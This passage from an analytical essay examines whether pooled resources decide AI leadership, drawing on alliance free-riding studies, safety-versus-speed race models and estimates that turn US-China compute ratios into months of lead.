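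The most important parameter here is a country's force multiplier, or how much military power it gets from its material resources. It corresponds to e, or conversion, in the product R × s × e. Kenkel and Ramsay find that it depends most on demographic and economic characteristics, and less on a country's type of government and geopolitical situation. If the same were true of AI, this would modestly favour the aggregate view, because conversion would depend largely on a country's people and economy, which its leaders cannot change quickly, and less on their choices.

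Kenkel and Ramsay also use the model to simulate disputes with different participants. They test whether the two world wars would have gone differently if the United States had joined sooner, given that its allies might then have done less. According to Poliscidata, the simulations suggest that earlier entry could plausibly have changed the outcomes, because the model gives the United States a high force multiplier. On this account, free riding offsets only part of what a strong new partner adds. A simulation is weaker evidence than an actual war, since it assumes that the governments of 1914 and 1939 behaved like those in the model. Still, it suggests that the Allied advantage in output after the Americans joined was real, though smaller than the ratio of the totals.

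### What allies contribute in practice

Joshua Alley tested Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that small members free ride in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021). For 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, he measured each state's share of the allies' combined GDP and compared changes in military spending. He found little evidence that states with a small share free ride, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*. Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group Alley belonged to, suggests this may be because the security an alliance provides is only partly a public good, or because the members bargain over who pays.

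This is good evidence that small members do not generally exploit large ones, but it does not show that allies contribute as much as they would under a single government. In the four-against-one contest, the allies are all the same size and hold back equally, so comparing small members with large ones would not reveal this, even though the allies' chance of winning had fallen from 4/5 to 2/3. Measuring the whole loss would require knowing what the coalition would have done if it had acted as one, which nobody can observe.

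NATO's history suggests when free riding is likely. Boudreau and Sanders collect studies showing that until 1966, while the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, members with larger economies also spent a larger share of GDP on defence. NATO then adopted flexible response, a doctrine of meeting small conventional attacks with conventional forces. More of the benefit now went to the country that did the spending, and studies found no significant link between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent from 1967 to 1992. Signs of free riding reappeared from 2004, and the link was significant in every year from 2011 to 2017. Pedersen and Ohrt, however, find no support for the claim that GDP determined the share members spent from 2009 to 2019. They agree that small allies still free ride, but less than the theory predicts, because some military spending brings benefits that only the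 spender receives.

Fang and Ramsay describe older cases in which the burden fell the other way. Just before the First World War, wealthy Britain and Germany contributed less to their alliances than poorer Russia and Austria-Hungary. For most of the interwar period, France bore most of the burden of defending the Rhine, although Britain had agreed that its own fate was tied to that frontier. Fang and Ramsay argue that whichever country proposes a joint action contributes a disproportionate amount to it, regardless of that country's size. They also argue that an ally offers more when the proposer could plausibly find another partner, because an ally that offers too little might then be left out.

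Elias studied 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies while fighting insurgents in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free rode on 45% of them. Here too, free riding depended on whether the United States could exclude the allies from the benefit.

Low spending can also have a harmless cause. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries with defence ties spend less, but attributes this more to efficiency than to free riding. For example, two countries that share a training ground don't each have to maintain their own, which lowers their combined budget but may not reduce their combined strength.

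### Rivalry and doubt among allies

Allies may also hold back fewer resources if they distrust one another. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler (2019) study a contest in which two of three states ally against the third. Each state divides its resources between production and arms. The winners take whatever the loser has not turned into arms, and allies split this in proportion to their contributions.

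If the three states are equally rich and the alliance is certain to hold, each ally spends about 10% of the world's resources on arms and the outsider spends about 25%. The allies hold two-thirds of all resources but have only a four-in-nine chance of winning. If there is instead an even chance that the alliance will collapse into a three-way fight, each ally spends about 15%, and the pair's chance of winning rises to five in nine. The allies spend more because their arms, which before mainly helped a partner, now also protect them against that partner.

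Distrust can also reverse Olson's pattern, in which small allies exploit large ones by contributing a smaller share of their resources. In Niou and Zeigler's example of unequal allies, one has 46% of all resources and the other 29%. Their equations imply that if there were no chance of a split, the stronger ally would put about 37% of its resources into arms and the weaker about 1%. When the chance of a split is 50%, the stronger commits 35% and the weaker about 45%.

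Their fear is realistic. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later fought each other.

A coalition still has little reason to want its members to distrust one another. Niou and Zeigler argue that some rivalry can leave the allies better off, but in their example with three equal states, an ally's expected payoff rises at most from about 0.123 to 0.125, because the extra arms use up nearly everything that the extra victories bring. The improved odds also include cases in which the alliance has broken up and a former ally wins, which is not a victory for the coalition. In this model, the pair's chance of winning also rises as the outsider gets richer, because there is more to seize. That is hard to reconcile with the world wars and is a reason not to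 rely on the exact numbers.

Competing AI firms in one country are in a similar position. Fear of falling behind each other may push them to invest more, but the extra compute goes into separate models.

A coalition may also want to prevent a challenge. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and any number of partners defending the status quo against one possible challenger. No state knows exactly how costly a war would be for the others. Deterrence can fail because the partners free ride or because each defender is unsure whether the others will fight. Which problem arises depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition. Making war more worthwhile for the great power strengthens deterrence but also makes the partners free ride more.

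The great power's dominance also determines whether adding members or capability to a coalition strengthens or weakens deterrence. Wolford and colleagues find that where extra members strengthen deterrence, extra capability weakens it, and vice versa. Counting a bloc's members and adding up their resources can therefore give opposite answers about whether adding to the bloc will discourage a rival. This finding is about deterring an attack, so it applies less to a race in which the rival is already competing.

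### When pooled effort adds up

A coalition comes closest to the full strength of its combined resources when victory benefits every member and no member's share reduces another's. In AI, protection from a hostile state's more capable systems could be such a benefit. The profits from a frontier model are not, because one member country's firm may take sales from another's.

Partners can preserve the incentive to contribute by dividing the prize according to each partner's contribution, as Boudreau and Sanders propose. In the four-against-one contest, this rule raises the allies' chance of winning from 1/2 to 4/5, even though each still decides alone. But each ally puts in much more effort, partly to take a larger share from the others, so its expected gain net of effort barely changes, from 0.117V to 0.120V. If the allies made a single joint decision and split the prize equally, they would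 win less often, at 2/3, but each would gain about 0.139V. Members may therefore find it hard to agree on the rule that gives them the best chance of winning, because another arrangement leaves them better off.

Even if four governments each do their full share, they can waste it by preparing for different battles. A unified command is meant to prevent this. Morey argues that a coalition's chances improve as its members surrender more control over their forces to a coalition-wide command. But governments have reasons to refuse, and Military Strategy Magazine lists disagreement over political and strategic aims, the loss of national authority, and equipment and staff that do not work well together. All of these problems could also affect a joint AI project, and European governments that pool compute must also decide whose researchers get to use it.

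Most remedies for free riding, such as dividing a prize by contribution or excluding a shirker, also require partners to know what each of them contributed. Niou and Zeigler cite experiments in which people gave more to a common fund when they could punish those who gave little. Chips are easy to count, but skill is much harder to check, so a government or firm could deliver every chip it promised to a joint project and still keep its best researchers for itself.

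## What models of technology races say about resources and strategy

In the alliance contest, a side's chance of winning was its share of total effort. Models of technology races derive each side's chance from how a discovery comes about. The oldest come from research on patents. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace them to Glenn Loury (1979) and to Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), among others. In these models, each firm decides once how much to invest, and the first to make the discovery takes the prize.

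### Random discovery and the case for merging

In the simplest race model, discovery is random and past work gives no advantage. Resources only raise the rate at which a project succeeds. A project with resources x succeeds at rate x^b, where b measures returns to scale. Doubling a project's resources doubles its rate if b = 1, raises it by only 41% if b = 0.5, and quadruples it if b = 2. A project's chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of all projects' rates.

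Suppose a bloc has 5 units of resources and its rival has 1. If the bloc runs a single project and b = 0.5, its rate is √5, or 2.24, against the rival's 1, so it wins 2.24/3.24 = 69% of the time. If it runs five projects with 1 unit each, each has the same rate as the rival, whatever b is, so the bloc wins 5/6 = 83% of the time.

| b | Bloc's chance with one project | Bloc's chance with five equal projects |
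|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 83% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 83% |

More generally, n equal projects that share resources R have a combined rate of

n × (R/n)^b = R^b × n^(1−b).

Splitting a bloc's resources among more projects (a larger n) lowers its chance of winning if b is above 1 and raises it if b is below 1. Merging the projects therefore improves the bloc's chances only if returns to scale are increasing.

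After the split, each of the five firms wins one race in six, as often as the rival does, so the bloc as a whole wins five in six. The bloc's chance may satisfy a government that only wants the winner to be one of its own firms, but it would do little to reassure investors in any one of them.

This test for merging assumes that the five projects succeed or fail independently. If all five try the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and the bloc has one chance instead of five. With b = 0.5, the merged project has a rate of 2.24. If the five separate projects overlap so much that they amount to only two independent attempts, their combined rate is 2, so merging is slightly better. If they amount to three, staying separate is better. Firms that use similar methods and hire one another's staff probably fall well short of full independence, which makes the case for merging somewhat stronger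 than b alone implies.

In this model, resources determine the odds, but a small rival always has some chance. If each new generation of AI models were a fresh race, a bloc with an 83% chance of winning each one would win ten in a row only 16% of the time. So the aggregate view could be right about the odds even if the smaller side sometimes led. Only the resources a project spends on the race count. A rich firm that invests little has a low rate, so the odds depend partly on how much each firm chooses to invest.

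### Head starts and overtaking

AI developers build on their earlier work, so a model that ignores past effort leaves out something important. *Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races* (Drew Fudenberg and co-authors, 1983) and *Racing with uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) model races in which firms can watch and respond to each other's progress. In such races a small lead can be enough to win, because the follower may stop spending if it sees that it is unlikely to catch up.

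An invented example shows how this happens. Two equal projects compete for a prize worth 100, and each pays 20 per round to stay in. In every round, one of them, chosen at random, completes a step. If both need one more step, each has an expected gain of 50 − 20 = 30. If instead one needs one step and the other needs two, the follower would pay 20 for an even chance of drawing level. Being level is worth 30, so that chance is worth only 15, and the follower gives up and leaves the leader to finish alone.

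Unequal resources change this. Suppose the leader still needs one step, but the follower has five times the leader's resources. The follower then completes five of every six steps and spends 20 a round, while the leader spends 4.

| Steps the larger project is behind | Its chance if it stays in | Its expected gain from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 63 |
| 1 | 69% | 33 |
| 2 | 58% | 7 |
| 3 | 48% | −14 |

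A fivefold advantage in resources outweighs a lead of one or two steps near the end of the race, but the larger project would give up if it were three steps behind. Earlier in the race, the same lead would matter much less. If the leader had ten steps left and the larger project twelve, the larger project would win more than 99% of the time, provided that both could continue. Kokotajlo faced this sort of trade-off when he weighed Israel's six-month lead against a much larger American stock of compute.

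Fudenberg and his co-authors (1983) also found that a follower can overtake the leader if progress comes in lucky jumps, since one success may put it ahead, or if the leader learns of the follower's progress too late to respond. A new method that makes earlier steps unnecessary would also let a follower overtake. When overtaking is possible, followers have more reason to stay in the race, and competition remains intense. Harris and Vickers found that the leader generally tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. The leader's extra effort may therefore widen a lead it first gained by luck.

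Followers in these models give up largely because second place is worth nothing. In the example with equal projects, a consolation prize of 10 for whoever is still in the race when it ends would be enough to keep the follower in. An AI developer with the second-best model can still sell it, and its government may pay it to continue for reasons other than profit. Small leads in AI are therefore unlikely to make serious rivals give up.

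### Trading safety for speed

The patent models do not include accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility that the winner of a race to build the first powerful AI causes a disaster, and many later models build on it.

Each of n teams has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes c as how fast a team could go with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

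First suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

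s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because when capabilities differ widely, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. To draw level, the second team must run at a safety of s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning on those terms is worth s − Δ to the second team and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

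s = Δ/e.

The leader can be this careful without tempting the second team to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and disaster follows 70% of the time. If the rivals are less hostile and e falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6. The formula quantifies how much caution a lead allows at a given level of hostility.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases when μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

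| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

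In all three cases the most capable team wins. Armstrong and his co-authors' model therefore fully supports the aggregate view of who leads, while the teams' choices determine how dangerous the race is. But the result about who wins is close to an assumption, because in the model a team cannot invest to become more capable, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory, and the only way to gain ground is to be less safe.

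Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the guarantee of victory. They study two states and treat capability as something that existing attributes such as GDP and military spending determine. Performance k is capability minus safety, as before, but state 1 now wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.3. If m is 1, it wins 57% of the time, and if m is 10, it wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit the result approaches that of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the better performer always wins. A low m suits a technology that requires a search through many unfamiliar ideas. A high m suits one that improves on an existing design, because it is then clearer how to turn resources into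 success.

For most values of the other quantities, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect makes public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. The finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that more information means more danger therefore depends partly on how its model determines the winner. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter too, partly because each side can then rely on the other to be careful.

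Beliefs can drive a race as much as real capabilities do. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Germany's resources did not change his decision, because he did not know how little progress Germany had made with them.

The decisiveness m is closely related to b, the returns to scale in the random-discovery race. If each equal step in capability takes the same multiple of compute, capability is the logarithm of resources x, and e^(m ln x) = x^m. If safety is also equal on both sides, a project's chance of winning is its share of the total x^m, just as in the random-discovery race with b = m. A bloc would then gain from merging its projects when m is above 1. But high decisiveness also gives the remaining rivals a stronger reason to neglect safety, so a merger that improves the bloc's odds may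 not make the race safer.

The effect of a large lead on safety is less certain than the formula s = Δ/e implies. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also models two states that can give up safety for speed. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If that is right, a resource advantage makes the race safer only when the rivals can tolerate losing to each other.

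### More rivals, with the same or greater resources

Splitting a bloc into more projects can change both the number of rivals and the resources each one has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates these two changes in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the industry's total is fixed. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

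The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms still race even though achieving AGI no longer has a positive expected value but a negative one. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so while others are racing it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China. Each country may move early for fear that the other will move first, although standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing great uncertainty will wait.

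In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms have more to devote to precautions. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a fragmented one. These results assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources and that the total stays fixed when a firm enters, whereas a new entrant might bring its own money and researchers.

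*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three co-authors, presents a model that points the other way. Danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but additional ones reduce recklessness. All players choose the same level of risky activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can persist. An observer would then learn little about how dangerous a race will be from a bloc's total resources, but might learn a great deal from the character of one competitor. Since Polborn worked on both papers, the claim that more rivals always make a race more dangerous is better treated as a result of particular assumptions than as a law.

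### Two equal firms that can slow down

In *Racing to the Precipice* and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each developer decides only once how to balance speed against safety. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the better of the two firms' AI models is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits.

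A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Two firms that both slow from full speed to g each give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, since its rival keeps moving. These two amounts divide the possibilities into three:

- If the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace.
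- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would rather slow down even against a rival that never does.
- Between the two, both racing and a safe joint pace are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the lower boundary is 0.5 and the upper one is 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a danger of 0.9. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to make it reject slowing down, even though both firms would gain if the rival responded by slowing down too.

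Secrecy makes this cooperation harder. If a firm can hide its newest models for a lag of L, it can race unseen and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside laboratories could shorten the lag. But when the danger is above the upper boundary, the firms can sustain a joint pace no matter how long the lag is.

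The firms' choices determine all of these results, but only because the model gives both firms the same resources and top speed. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how long a firm with five times its rival's compute would be willing to wait for that rival.

### A calibrated race between laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race of this kind. The paper covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize.

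Gan asks how large a cut in danger, measured as hazard added up over the takeoff period, would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. If a common rule slowed every laboratory together, none would lose ground to the others, and they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. When three laboratories choose separately, each requires a cut of 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5 come from the risk of losing the prize to a rival.

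| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for three laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the figures in the row for three racing laboratories. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The other rows follow from that choice, so they show what the scenario implies and are not estimates of the real risk. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below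 about 12%, no reward for speed, however strong, would make the laboratories race at the assumed pace.

Gan's laboratories have equal compute, but the model also implies how much time a laboratory with less would lose. Progress rises with the square root of research compute, and everyone's compute doubles every six months. A laboratory with a fifth of the compute and the same research share would take

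12 × log₂(1 + √5 × (2^1.5 − 1)) ≈ 28 months

instead of 18. At the strength of prize Gan chose, ten months' head start gives the larger laboratory a 68% chance against the smaller one. That is almost the same as the 69% for one project with five times its rival's resources when b = 0.5. The closeness is partly a coincidence, because the strength of the prize comes from the scenario. But both calculations assume that returns to resources diminish, and in both a fivefold advantage gives odds of only about two to one.

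A developer can also make up for a shortage of compute by taking fewer precautions. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster than careful ones and avoid the cost of precautions. If progress rises with the square root of compute, a developer that becomes 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety gains as much speed as it would from 2.25 times the compute.

In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response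 depends on the size of the prize, and rivals react to modest restraint by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the rest of a laboratory's value.

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published all its findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so the race would slow to its pace under the common rule. This result depends on complete, immediate publication and on there being no foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. A bloc whose rival could read everything it published would therefore face a different problem.

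Laboratories with different amounts of compute arrive at different times, but the large differences in the table come from how they choose to use that compute. This is partly because Gan allows such a wide range of choices. Cutting research from 50% of compute to 0.06% is a more than 800-fold reduction, far larger than any difference in compute between laboratories that people would normally call rivals.

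### When states would agree to stop

A moratorium is the most extreme form of slowing down. Critics say that a state would never agree to one, because whoever continued would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this claim for artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

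In one model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model has four other quantities: the gap in the states' capability, which combines compute, research progress and GDP; the advantage of winning; the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible; and the harm from losing control of it. In this model, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing to the other side.

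In a simplified version with two equal states, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is certain to win, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A state would therefore keep to the pause if the other did, provided it thought a catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good.

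But if the other state races, a state that pauses gives up any chance of winning and still doesn't avoid the catastrophe. In this simplified version, each state therefore does what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust, and they find three other possibilities. The harm from a catastrophe may be so great that both states pause whatever the other does, or small enough that both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. When they are far apart, the front-runner may prefer to pause while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

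Resources help decide which of these situations the states are in, because they set the gap. But the authors focus mainly on how harmful each government believes a loss of control would be, and they argue that this perceived harm is rising. Their evidence, mainly open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls, shows growing concern among researchers and the public. It does not show that the American and Chinese governments would each consider a catastrophe more than twice as bad as winning would be good. It also matters that the governments can choose only between racing and a complete pause. If they could choose a pace in between, each might be tempted to go slightly faster than its rival, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* are.

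*IAEA Solution* (2022) models another strategy, in which the leader shares part of its technology with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kinds. This can work in some conditions where paying the laggard would fail. Success depends critically on the gap between them, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large, plausibly because a leader only slightly ahead has little to offer, and one far ahead has little reason to share when the laggard poses little threat.

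## How long a lead extra computing power, talent and data can buy

In models of technology races, much depends on how far ahead the leader is. Researchers have measured the gap between the United States and China in both resources and the quality of their best AI models, so it is possible to check how well the resource gap explains the quality gap.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now heads, estimates that the United States had about 75% of compute in 2024 and China about 15%, the same shares as in the Oxford Martin blueprint. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if smuggling into China continues and Chinese factories make more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. By these estimates, the United States has five or six times as much compute as China.

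These totals include compute used to serve customers as well as to develop new models, and they may exclude chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia rent capacity to Chinese companies, although the US government has recently tightened its rules on this. Much of China's own share is also built on foreign technology. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

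### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data run to December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. In spring 2025, RAND had predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year.

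The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the capability scores that best fit all the results together. This reduces the need to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count.

Readings from 2026 vary a lot with the test.

| Chinese model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
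| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government evaluation | 8 |
| Models before GLM-5.2 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Models before GLM-5.2 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index for cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The first row comes from a US government centre that reported a widening gap. The Decoder suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda, and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made the comparison of public and private benchmarks. Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks, and he thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally training their models to those tests, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. One exception is GLM-5.2,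 which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June. It beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on a new test that Zhipu could not have trained it for.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, about five months behind on one index and less than two months behind on the other. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. scaling01 regards this index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability.

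Press reports often express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index declared that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. On a chess-style scale, a model rated 1,500 is 2.7% ahead of one rated 1,460, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing how people vote.

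Percentage gaps are also misleading near the top of a test. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had fallen to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, so DeepSeek missed about 14% more points than Anthropic. Neither the 3% nor the 14% shows how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up.

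By late November the mood had reversed. Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, and that the gap could reach nine months if American firms make their models harder to learn from. The article also describes a six-to-seven-month gap in general intelligence, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured that gap only in cybersecurity. The newest overall estimate, which ChinaTalk published in December, is six to seven months, close to the average since 2023.

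All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. scaling01 also estimates how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score 11 months later. The gap measured backwards was only about five months because Kimi K3 was still too weak for Mythos Preview to affect the comparison. Release dates can also hide part of a lead. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

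### From a ratio of compute to a lead in months

A fivefold resource advantage gives a lead of no more than seven months, because AI developers increase their resources so quickly that a follower soon has as much as the leader had before.

Effective compute is compute adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose that it multiplies by g each year on both sides, and that the leader always has r times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, when

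g^L = r, so L = ln(r) / ln(g).

Common estimates are that the compute behind leading models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together they give g = 5 × 3 = 15. A fivefold advantage is then worth

ln(5) / ln(15) = 0.59 years,

or about seven months. The threefold figure comes from the period up to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training, so algorithms may be improving faster. The table also shows what happens if they improve sixfold, which makes g = 30.

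| Advantage in compute | Lead if algorithms improve 3x a year | Lead if they improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 5x | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 10x | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 16x | 12.3 months | 9.8 months |

Each doubling of the advantage adds about three months to the lead. The two-year lead hoped for in *Situational Awareness* would need an advantage of 15², or 225 to one. An American leader that gave up half its compute would lose only about three months. This is another reason ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose relatively little of its lead by slowing down.

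The formula is equally useful for judging the single-actor view, because a project that doubles its conversion gains the same three months as a bloc that doubles its chips.

Slower growth would make the same advantage last longer. If compute only doubled each year while algorithms still improved threefold, a fivefold advantage would be worth about 11 months. If AI greatly speeds up research on both sides, the lead in months will shrink.

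The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at any given time. Suppose instead that the follower gets each new method as late as it gets everything else. Better algorithms then no longer help it catch up, because the leader has always moved on to better ones still. Only growth in compute does, and a fivefold advantage becomes worth

ln(5) / ln(5) = 1 year.

A 16-fold advantage would be worth 21 months. How quickly methods spread therefore matters almost as much as the ratio of chips.

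### Five to one or sixteen to one

Estimates of the American compute advantage vary too widely for the formula to give a reliable result. RAND writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times" China's compute, but the shares in its chart imply 6.4 times. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also starts from a tenfold advantage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a higher ratio of 16 to one, which some accounts describe as training compute and others as total compute.

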